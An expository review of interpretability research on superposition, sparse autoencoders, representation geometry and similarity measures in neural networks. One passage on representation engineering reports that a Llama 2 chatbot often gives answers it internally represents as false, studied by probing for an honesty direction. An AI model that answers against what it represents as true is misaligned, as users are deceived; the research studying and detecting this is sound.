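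The features may have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. The rotated wheel-and-window layer was like this before the ReLU. A network might even have a good reason for such an arrangement. It can multiply two numbers by using the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and approximating each square with a few ReLU neurons. For 3 and 5, this gives 16 − 1 = 15. Someone who varied x and y separately would find neurons that respond to both, although the problem has exactly two dimensions and nothing is short of space. One could reply that x + y and x − y are the real features here, in which case the neurons only look polysemantic because the observer started with the wrong concepts. Similarly, a neuron that tracked the entropy of a gas would puzzle anyone who had not studied thermodynamics, because it would respond both to heating and to the mixing of two different gases.

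The network may also use something other than directions to represent features. For example, a neuron's activation could be 1 for cats, 2 for cars and 3 for trees. These three meanings would share one direction and differ only in the amount of activation. Researchers at the company Conjecture found a hint of something like this in InceptionV1, where multiplying one layer's activations by a constant changed their meaning for later layers. If every feature were a direction, we would expect the multiplication to change the features' strength but not their meaning.

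Finally, the network may store a dense code with no meaningful parts. Eight neurons that are either on or off can form 256 patterns, one for each of 256 names. Each neuron would then be active for 128 unrelated names. Counting every pattern as a feature would amount to listing the names. Mathematicians have shown that networks can in principle memorise data in this way, though their constructions often need such extreme weights that training is unlikely to produce them.

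Several features can come to share a neuron by accident, even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues describe work by Victor Lecomte and others on such networks. Random starting weights sometimes assigned several features to the same neuron, and pressure towards sparse activity during training kept them there.

Judging whether a neuron is polysemantic is also harder than it seems. The survey cites a 2021 study by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found that the examples that most strongly activated a random direction in a language model looked coherent about as often as those for a neuron. In image networks, by contrast, Bau and colleagues found that rotating the axes destroyed most of the matches with human concepts. The two studies used different networks and methods, but the language-model result suggests that people can see a theme in almost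 any short list of examples. They could make the same mistake with directions that researchers propose as features.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All the arithmetic above assumes that a feature has a direction and that features combine by addition. This is the linear representation hypothesis. In symbols, the activations h for an input are roughly

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

where each w is a feature's direction and each f is the feature's strength in that input. If one direction stands for "written in French" and another for "mentions a dog", a French sentence about a dog should produce roughly the sum of the two, plus whatever else the sentence contains. The imaginary neuron with different levels for cats, cars and trees breaks this rule.

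The linear representation hypothesis and superposition are easy to confuse because the same researchers often defend both. A network with 100 dimensions and ten perpendicular features would satisfy the hypothesis without any superposition. Researchers often show that they can read a concept from a direction, or change a model's behaviour by pushing its activations along one. Such a result supports the hypothesis for that concept, but it doesn't show that the model has more features than dimensions.

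Elhage and colleagues give two reasons to believe the hypothesis. First, it often works. In some word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", as if royalty and gender each had a direction. Second, networks consist mostly of weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature has a direction. A more complicated format would take extra layers to decode. They suspect that such formats are possible but generally inefficient.

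Sharkey and colleagues distinguish the weak claim that some concepts have directions from the strong claim that all do. The strong claim has counterexamples in some language models, where certain concepts take up several dimensions at once and certain quantities lie along curves. The superposition argument depends only on the weak claim, because it can be limited to concepts that have directions. Olah and colleagues' first claim, that features in their sense are the fundamental unit of a network, also requires concepts without single directions to be either rare or reducible to concepts that have them.

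Researchers also haven't settled on what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and mainly used the one that defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron. On this definition, a network in superposition is a compressed imitation of a larger network in which each feature has its own neuron. But that larger network usually doesn't exist, so nobody can check a proposed feature just by examining the network at hand.

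### Superposition in trained models

The toy networks prove that training can produce superposition. Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear how much of this carried over to real networks, and they were least sure about the geometric shapes. Work in 2025 and 2026 has tested several predictions, with mixed results.

The output layer of a language model is the easiest place to look, because it has a direction for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary, and researchers can read those directions from the weights. In a study that Shi and colleagues review, Liu and colleagues (2025) treated each token as a feature. In a model of width m, random directions typically have a squared overlap of 1/m, so they predicted that the model's error would fall as 1/m as the width grew. In open language models, they found that it fell roughly as m to the power −0.91. Doubling the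 width therefore reduces the relevant part of the error to about 53 percent of its previous value, compared with the predicted 50 percent. This result fits superposition well but does not prove that superposition is the cause, and the study did not look at the middle layers, where most of the disputed neurons are.

For middle layers, researchers have to estimate the features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, do this with sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions from a layer's activations. They calculate each dictionary unit's share p of the total activity and combine the shares into an effective number of features:

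F = exp(−p₁ log p₁ − p₂ log p₂ − …)

The effective number of features, F, is 4 when four features have equal shares of the activity. If one has 97 percent and the others have 1 percent each, F is only about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition, and a value above 1 means the effective number of features exceeds the number of neurons.

In toy networks, where the right answer is known, the measure's correlation with that answer was 0.94. Networks trained on small algorithmic tasks scored 1 or less, possibly because the features of those tasks are not sparse. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the score was highest in the early layers. But for a real model, F counts units in a dictionary that the researchers trained. If the dictionary splits one feature of the network into several units, the measure will indicate superposition that isn't there.

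Bereska and colleagues used the measure to test a prediction about adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a network give the wrong answer. An attacker can use interference to build them by slightly activating many features that all overlap with the same target. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. If superposition were the general cause of this vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that it did when the task was complex or the network small, but that robust networks with spare capacity could have a larger number of effective features than before.

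Kong and colleagues (2026) instead increased the number of neurons. They split neurons into several with fewer connections each, keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. On small logical tasks, this reduced polysemanticity and improved accuracy, especially when there were many features per neuron. We would expect this if a shortage of neurons causes polysemanticity. Splitting neurons also improved the accuracy of several image classifiers. Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that mixture-of-experts models, which have many neurons but use only some of them for any one input, would have less superposition than ordinary models. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

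The evidence that trained networks compute in superposition is more contentious. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to compute on more features than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the network's design had slightly mixed the features in the target output, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

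Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the task without the mixing. Trained on squared errors, the network handled half of the features and dropped the others, so features did not share neurons. They then trained on the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors much more weight. One error of 1 and four errors of 0.5 have the same total when squared, but with fourth powers the total for the four smaller errors is only a quarter as large. The network now spread each feature over five to seven neurons and gave each neuron 10 to 12 features. Whether a network computes in superposition may therefore depend on details of its training that have little to do with how sparse its features are.

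A network can also contain computed features that training did not produce. Hänni and colleagues (2024) proved that if a suitable random layer is wide enough, a probe can read from it whether any two of its input features are both present. A probe that finds such a combination in a trained model might therefore be finding something that was there before training. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has yet measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from the alternatives.

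## Do the methods for finding features find the network's own units?

Bereska and colleagues' count of features depends on the dictionary used, as do most claims about the features of large models. Many researchers hoped that a big enough dictionary would list the network's own features, with one unit for each. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call such a set of units canonical. A canonical set must be unique (everyone who looks finds the same units), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones).

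### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, whose own weights stay fixed. It usually has many more units than the layer under study has neurons. Given a list of activations x, it does two things:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x′ = W₂f + b₂

The first line is the encoder, which computes a number for every unit in the dictionary. Nearly all of these numbers should be zero, so researchers call f a sparse code. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds x by multiplying each unit's direction in activation space by the unit's number and adding up the results. A unit together with its direction is a dictionary feature.

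Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce a loss with two terms:

loss = |x − x′|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the units. The researcher chooses λ to set the penalty's weight.

An SAE can be tested on Elhage and colleagues' pentagon, which has five features in two dimensions. Suppose the SAE has five units whose decoder directions match the pentagon. Its encoder directions point the same way with a length of 1.45, and each bias is −0.45. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, then x is (1, 0). Unit 1 has an activation of 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and the bias is just large enough to keep the other four units at zero, as in the toy network. The code is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the decoder reconstructs (1, 0) exactly.

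With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.1, all of it from the penalty. If unit 1's activation fell to 0.95, the loss would fall to 0.05² + 0.095 = 0.0975. The penalty therefore makes this kind of SAE underestimate how strong a feature is. Newer designs avoid the problem by limiting activity in other ways. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero.

The training loss depends only on how well a few directions can reconstruct the activations, not on whether a person can understand a unit or whether the rest of the network uses it.

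A transcoder has the same parts but a different target. Its encoder receives the input to a layer, and its decoder has to produce the layer's output, y:

loss = |y − y′|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Each transcoder unit has one direction that activates it and another that it adds to the output. Researchers can use these directions to trace a signal through a layer, so they use transcoders to build attribution graphs, which map how dictionary features influence one another. But a transcoder could produce the same output as the layer through different steps.

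### The first dictionaries

In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model and obtained thousands of dictionary features. Some responded to Arabic text, others to DNA sequences or legal terms. One of the researchers rated 162 units, some neurons and some features, and found the features much easier to understand.

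In 2024 another Anthropic team did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model the company sold as a chatbot. One dictionary feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and manipulating it made the chatbot bring the bridge into all its answers. This is better evidence than a list of texts that activate the feature, because the intervention changed the model's behaviour. It shows that later layers respond to the feature's direction, but they might respond just as well to many directions that are not in any dictionary.

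### Do people understand dictionary features better than neurons?

Ratings from one person, who was also one of the researchers, are weak evidence that people in general find dictionary features clearer. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested this with 481 people online, using 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. On every trial, participants saw nine images on the right that strongly activated a unit, nine on the left that hardly activated it, and two in the middle. They had to choose the middle image that belonged with those on the right. Each participant was tested on either neurons or dictionary features, not both.

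Colin and colleagues found the dictionary features with non-negative matrix factorisation, not an SAE. This method approximates a table of activations by multiplying two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers, so it describes each image's activations as a sum of patterns that cannot cancel each other out. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

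| Experiment | Network | Correct answers, neurons | Correct answers, dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II, with matched categories | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III, with matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In the first experiment, people could sometimes answer correctly without understanding the unit. If the images on the left were all of monkeys, for instance, they could choose the middle image that had no monkey in it. For the other two experiments, the researchers chose images for the left from the same or similar categories as those on the right, but they think this only partly solved the problem.

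The gaps look small partly because guessing alone gives 50 percent. If participants always answered correctly when they recognised the pattern and guessed when they didn't, then in the second experiment they recognised it for 52 percent of the neurons and 70 percent of the dictionary features. Scores for dictionary features rose in deeper layers of both networks, while those for neurons showed no significant trend.

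Dictionary features are easier to understand than neurons, at least in ResNet50 and VGG16, though people also understood many neurons. The comparison may slightly favour the dictionary, which had ten candidate features for each neuron, but the researchers did not choose among them by how clear they looked. By the researchers' estimates, the networks' decisions were about as sensitive to dictionary features as to neurons in ResNet50, and slightly more sensitive to the features in VGG16, so irrelevance does not explain why the features were clearer. But each dictionary was built from the images that most strongly activated one neuron, so the experiments do not test a dictionary meant to cover a whole layer.

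### Splitting and absorption

The units researchers find depend on how large a dictionary they choose to train. Bricken and colleagues found a dictionary feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. This effect, called feature splitting, need not be a problem, since both dictionaries could be right, just as an animal can be both a bird and a sparrow.

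Leask and colleagues tested whether smaller SAEs miss things that larger ones find. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 units, and inserted units from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Many of the inserted units made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller dictionary already covered what they represented and the reconstruction now contained it twice. Others made the reconstruction better, so the smaller dictionary must have been missing something. The dictionary of 1,536 units had a unit for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary of 768 had nothing much like it. They repeated the test for each doubling up to 12,288 units and found missing units every time.

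"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether units are atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE described each of 49,152 directions as a sum of pieces from a dictionary of 2,304, using about four pieces on average. The direction for Albert Einstein contained pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with E. Given only descriptions of a unit's pieces, a language model picked the right unit from five options 73 percent of the time. The pieces also resembled the units of smaller dictionaries trained directly on GPT-2.

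The pieces accounted for only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. The remaining 45 percent might contain what distinguishes the Einstein direction from that of any other famous German scientist. The network could also have a separate direction for Einstein that happens to lie near those of related concepts. So the result shows that many directions share components, which is a slightly weaker claim than that the network builds its Einstein direction from them.

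The sparsity penalty is a more general reason to expect these methods to find the wrong units. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. Suppose all six directions are perpendicular and a blue square activates the blue and square directions at strength 1 each.

- A dictionary with the network's six features needs two active units for a blue square, at a cost of 2λ.
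- A dictionary with nine units, one for each combination, needs only one. Its direction lies midway between blue and square, its activation is √2, and the cost is 1.41λ.

A dictionary of the network's six actual features and a dictionary of nine combinations of them both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second has the lower loss. Given enough units, training would therefore favour the nine combinations.

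In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues described a related failure called absorption. Suppose one unit responds to words that start with L and another to the word "lion". If the lion unit's direction already includes the direction for starting with L, the first unit can stay inactive on "lion", which makes the code sparser. A researcher who labels the first unit "starts with L" will be right about most words and may never notice the exceptions. The first unit therefore falls short if a unit is supposed to mean the same thing in every context.

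### The same data, different features

An SAE begins training with random weights. If it finds the network's own units, the starting point shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each unit in one dictionary with a unit in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a unit as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were each within about 45 degrees of its partner's. This standard is generous, because two random directions in that space are almost always close to 90 degrees apart.

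The two dictionaries for Pythia-160M, a small model, each had about 32,000 units and shared 42 percent of them. The two for Llama 3 8B each had about 131,000 units and shared 30 percent. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the units in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared units were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A researcher who trained a single dictionary could easily miss a unit like this. Agreement was higher with older SAE designs that use the sparsity penalty and with longer training, but lower with larger dictionaries. This last result counts against the expectation that dictionaries will converge on the true list of features as they grow.

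In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement between dictionaries. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 units on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each unit in one dictionary had a close match in the others. On average, a unit had a match in about 75 percent of the other dictionaries, though most units had one in either nearly all of them or hardly any. The figure is probably higher partly because the dictionaries were smaller.

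They then compared stable units, which reappeared at least 95 percent of the time, with unstable ones, which reappeared at most 5 percent of the time. The unstable units were active less often, and their descriptions were more likely to mention word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. To allow for the difference in activity, the researchers removed four times as many unstable units as stable ones, but this still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing the stable ones.

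The directions of the unstable units, however, were concentrated in a region with fewer dimensions than the whole layer, and this region was much the same from one dictionary to the next, so the units were not just noise. If a network uses a plane with no privileged basis, two SAEs may describe it with different pairs of axes. The plane would then recur even though no single direction did, and it would be a better candidate for the network's own unit than any direction in it. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the stable units from many runs into a new dictionary, which reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.

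### Random networks and random dictionaries

A dictionary has far too many units for people to inspect, so researchers usually give a language model texts that activate a unit and have it write a description of the unit. A model then uses the description to predict which words or passages in other texts activate the unit. The unit's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced their weights with random numbers, and trained SAEs on the activations. The automated interpretability scores for the random and trained versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained version scored clearly higher in the smallest. Bricken and colleagues had found a similar difference in their one-layer model. As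 a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word in the input with a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

A random network can yield units with good descriptions because its input already has structure. Suppose that the input is a sum of a few directions out of many, which we can write as x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros. A layer of random weights W turns this into

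Wx = (WD)z

The directions are different, but the sparse list z is the same as before. An SAE could therefore find a unit for some rare word in a random network, and its description would be perfectly accurate. (A real layer also applies a nonlinear function, but in Heap and colleagues' small simulations the sparse structure survived that too.)

The trained and random models did differ in the range of words their units responded to. In the trained models, this range was wider in later layers, as we would expect if the model were building more abstract features, while units in the random models responded to only one or a few words in every layer. So the SAEs did find something that training had produced, but the average score didn't reflect it. Heap and colleagues therefore criticize the scores and do not conclude that SAEs fail on trained models.

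In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reversed the test by using real networks and partly random dictionaries. In their most successful version, every decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, these dictionaries scored 0.87 for automated descriptions, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. Another test measured fact editing, in which a researcher changes a few units so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French. The partly random dictionaries scored 0.73 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72.

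These dictionaries were not fully random, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction move by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to give it an overlap of 0.6 with a feature that was originally perpendicular to it, whereas a random direction in this 2,304-dimensional space would typically have an overlap of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions, the dictionaries explained 58 percent of the variance in the activations, against 85 percent for an ordinary SAE, and the editing scores dropped to about 0.6. Learning the directions evidently helps. But dictionaries with directions far from an ordinary SAE's can pass the usual tests almost as well, so passing them is poor evidence that a particular set of directions belongs to the network.

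### Detecting known concepts

Researchers can also judge a dictionary by its usefulness. If its units match the concepts a model works with, they should need only a few units to detect a concept, and that should help most when examples are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball.

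Their main baseline was logistic regression, which learns a weighted sum of the model's activations and converts it into a probability. For the SAE method, they picked the 16 or 128 dictionary features whose activity differed most between "yes" and "no" examples and ran logistic regression on those alone. For each task, they then chose whichever of several methods did best on a set of practice examples and applied it to new ones. With the SAE method among the options, they chose it for 14 of the 113 tasks and got slightly worse results overall than without it. Including it also gave no overall advantage when there were few examples or when one answer was much rarer than the other. When the training data contained wrong labels, the SAE method showed no advantage over logistic regression in a direct comparison.

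The SAE method often did worse than logistic regression when the new examples differed in kind from the training examples. One dictionary feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but did not respond to the French translation. It was closer to a detector for two English words than to the model's concept of a living room, though a researcher might have mistaken it for that concept.

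These results are a stronger argument against using SAEs as detectors than against the existence of features. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so logistic regression on the originals has an advantage. The regression can also use information that the network ignores, so the better detector isn't necessarily the better account of the network. Kantamneni and colleagues say that even the model's true features might have helped only a little, and they don't regard their study as a wholesale critique of SAEs.

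### What defenders of features can reply

Defenders of features can also argue that features may exist even if the tools for finding them are bad. The best support comes from another experiment by Korznikov and colleagues. They made artificial activations out of 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of units and the correct sparsity. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in real models, TopK recovered 43 percent and the others 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

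The SAE missed features that were there by construction, so an SAE's failure to find features in a real network does not show that the network has none. But the SAE also rebuilt the activations fairly well with mostly the wrong units, so successful reconstruction is not evidence for features either. Anyone who blames every failure on the SAE therefore needs another way to show that the features exist.

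Peng and colleagues defend SAEs on different grounds. They observe that the negative results come from tasks in which the researcher chooses a concept in advance, then tries to detect it or make a model express it. They argue that SAEs do better when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. For example, to find out what makes people click on headlines, a researcher can train an SAE on representations of headlines and see which units predict clicks. Logistic regression could detect a concept such as surprise in a headline, but only if the researcher had already thought to look for it.

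The distinction is useful, though other methods can also be used for discovery. In a dataset of human and AI writing, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that the SAE feature that best separated the two responded mainly to punctuation, which led them to discover that the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. They later found that they could have learned this from a logistic regression classifier by running it on other text and looking at where it responded most. An SAE still has the advantage of separating many such clues, which the classifier combines into one.

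Discovery also doesn't always require the network's own units. In the study of headlines, a unit only has to pick out a real property of the text, whether or not the language model uses that property. Peng and colleagues' other main example, finding which concepts a model represents after it has written the first line of a poem, is more demanding. A dictionary feature may suggest that the model already represents a rhyme for the second line, but a good description of the feature can't confirm this. Researchers have to change the feature's activation and see whether the model writes a different second line.

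## What does the geometry of a whole layer show?

A sparse autoencoder splits a layer's activity into thousands of pieces, which researchers interpret one at a time. Researchers can instead study the activity as a whole and where it lies in activation space, as neuroscientists who look for manifolds in the brain already do. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to language models. They compared research on artificial neurons and circuits to the Sherringtonian view of the brain, and favored the Hopfieldian view.

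### Finding a direction and pushing along it

To find a direction for honesty, Zou and colleagues run a chatbot on the same statements under two instructions, one to be honest and one to lie. They subtract one set of activations from the other, which removes most of what the two runs share, such as the topic. They flip the sign of every second difference and apply PCA to find the direction along which the differences vary most. (Without the flips, PCA would subtract the average difference, which is the very thing they want.)

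Here is an invented example with two neurons and two statements.

| Statement | Told to be honest | Told to lie | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 4 | 2, 1 | 4, 3 |
| 2 | 5, 6 | 1, 3 | 4, 3 |

Scaled to a length of 1, the shared direction is v = (0.8, 0.6). To read honesty from a state, multiply matching coordinates and add. The honest runs score 7.2 and 7.6, and the dishonest ones 2.2 and 2.6. A new state R = (3, 1) scores 3.0, so it looks dishonest. To steer the model towards honesty, add a multiple of v:

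R′ = R + 5v = (7, 4)

The new score is 8.0. To remove the concept instead, subtract 3v, which leaves (0.6, −0.8) and a score of 0.

Zou and colleagues tested a truthfulness direction on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The answer to which the largest Llama 2 chatbot assigned the highest probability was right 30 percent of the time. Picking the answer with the highest score along the direction raised this to between 66 and 70 percent. They conclude that the model often gives answers it internally represents as false. But the result could also mean that the model contains information about truth that it doesn't use when it answers. Asking the model to rate how true each answer was closed much of the gap, reaching 59 percent.

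They treat such readings only as correlations, and warn that a direction that works for reading may fail for steering. They got much stronger control by computing a new difference for each input than by adding the same vector every time, which suggests that one fixed direction may be too simple a description.

### Circles and curves

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months too. A single direction would put the days on a line, with Monday and Sunday at opposite ends even though they are neighbours. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation of its axes splits it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible if they varied independently. A circle is irreducible because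 its two coordinates constrain each other. At the rightmost point, for instance, the height can only be zero.

The researchers asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. They then moved the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activations for that word to their average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer, so the models use information carried by the circle. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 of the 49 right, about as many as it would by guessing.

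Curves also make steering harder. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a 2026 essay from a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes a small model that predicts the next image of a car in a valley. The model's activations for the car's successive positions form a curve. When the researchers moved the activations along this curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hills. When they moved the activations in a straight line between two positions, the image became garbled. Some straight lines also crossed another part of the curve, and the car jumped to the corresponding place.

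For example, if the curve is a semicircle running from (1, 0) over the top to (−1, 0), the straight-line midpoint between its ends is (0, 0). That point isn't on the curve, so the model never had to handle it in training. Adding a steering vector such as 5v always moves the state in a straight line. The car model is tiny, though, and position is obviously continuous, so the example can't show how often this matters in a language model.

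Following the curve doesn't always help either. Engels and colleagues had seen "very late" on Monday shift the model's state towards Tuesday, as if the circle also represented the time of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same kind of shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. When they moved the state halfway to the next day and asked the model what hour a train would leave, its prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours, while an equal push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

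In ordinary web text, too, the states formed seven clusters after the researchers subtracted shifts that affected all the days alike. Sentences that left the day uncertain moved the state towards the centre of the circle rather than around it. The model therefore seems to have seven states arranged in a circle, with the arcs between them added by the researchers' fitted curve. This doesn't contradict the car example, because a car's position is continuous, unlike the day of the week. But we need to test whether a model uses the points between its known states before treating a fitted curve as the unit of explanation.

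### How a language model knows when a line is full

The most complete account of a model using a curve is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic chatbot, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. In one example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42 and the next word is "aluminum". With the space before it and the full stop after it, the word needs ten more characters, so the model should start a new line. But the model receives text as a list of numbered tokens, which don't include their length in characters.

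As the number of characters so far goes from 1 to 150, the model's average states form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variation. The model therefore does not store the count along a single direction, although a linear readout can recover it almost perfectly. When the researchers removed those six dimensions, the model's predictions got much worse mainly where a line break was due. Substituting the average state for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

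The model compares the count with the width of earlier lines using attention heads, parts of a language model that bring information from earlier positions to the current one. A head turns the current state into a "query" and each earlier state into a "key", and draws most on the positions whose keys best match the query. The model's state at the end of the previous line represents that line's width, also on a curve. Certain heads twist the two curves so that a count matches a slightly larger width. As a result, they attend to the previous line break only when the current line is nearly full.

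A simplified version uses a circle with 6 degrees per character. A width of 50 is at 300 degrees. The head rotates every count by 30 degrees, or five characters, and measures the match by the cosine of the remaining angle:

| Characters so far | Angle | Angle after rotation | Match with width 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 180° | 210° | 0 |
| 40 | 240° | 270° | 0.87 |
| 45 | 270° | 300° | 1 |

The same rotation works for other widths. If the limit is 40, the best match comes at 35. A model that stored each quantity as a single number couldn't do this, because the head would only multiply them. The products would be 45 × 50 = 2,250 and 35 × 40 = 1,400, although both lines have five characters left.

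One head alone gives nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Near the end of the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary the researchers derived from average states ranked a place that needed a line break above one that didn't 91 percent of the time.

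The researchers also traced how the model builds the curve. Five heads in the first layer each contribute a nearly straight piece, and these pieces add up to the curve. Heads in the next layer then sharpen the estimate. The curve is the clearest unit here, but the explanation also depends on knowing which heads build it and which compare it with the line width.

### One curve, many dictionary features

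Gurnee and colleagues first found the curve as ten separate dictionary features, each active over its own range of counts, much as place cells in an animal's brain are active in particular locations. Usually about two features were active at a time. Blending neighbouring features reproduced the curve closely, so the ten features and the curve describe nearly the same thing.

Engels and colleagues explain that a sparse autoencoder divides a curve in this way because of its sparsity penalty. Two dictionary features at right angles could describe every point on a circle, but most points would need both to be active. The penalty is lower when one matching feature is active instead of two, as with the blue square in Leask and colleagues' example, so the autoencoder learns many features spread around the circle.

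Dictionary features can be hard to recognise as parts of a larger structure. Goodfire found a curve in a language model that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The features that reconstruct it have labels such as words starting with "Port", the word "Horde" in games, and descriptions of triangles. It is hard to guess from these labels that rhyme connects the features. Gurnee and colleagues call this fragmentation a "complexity tax".

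But the dictionary was still useful for finding the curve. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study line breaks without one and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model didn't represent cleanly. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping dictionary features with similar directions. A curve is much easier to describe once someone knows what varies along it, and nobody knows this for most of what a language model represents.

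### Comparing whole layers

Researchers also use geometry to compare two networks, or a network with a brain, without interpreting any part of either. They give both systems the same inputs and compare the responses. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how similar each system's responses are for every pair of inputs, then correlates one system's similarities with the other's. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) makes a closely related comparison. Linear regression tests how well one system's responses can be predicted from the other's.

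Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, showed that all three can give low scores to networks with identical features. If a network gives its features overlapping directions, two inputs with different features will look partly alike, and how alike depends on which directions overlap. For features that are uncorrelated and vary equally around zero, the RSA and CKA scores approach

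score = sum of GₐG_b / √(sum of Gₐ² × sum of G_b²)

where Gₐ and G_b are tables of the overlaps between every pair of feature directions in the two networks, and each sum runs over matching entries.

The pentagon with five features in two dimensions gives an extreme case. Suppose one network arranges the features around the pentagon in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. Features that are neighbours in one network are then not neighbours in the other. Each feature's overlap with itself is 1 in both tables, so these five entries add 5 to the top line. The other 20 entries each add 0.309 × −0.809 = −0.25, for a total of −5. The score is exactly 0, although both networks store the same five features and can recover a lone feature equally well.

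With random directions, two networks with m neurons and the same n features score about m/n when n is much larger than m. With 1,000 neurons and 10,000 features, the score would be only about 0.1. In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that networks that shared only some of their features but packed them less tightly could score higher than networks that shared all of them. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model and a brain represent different things. Khosla and Williams pointed out that such measures can also make the opposite error and hide differences between single neurons.

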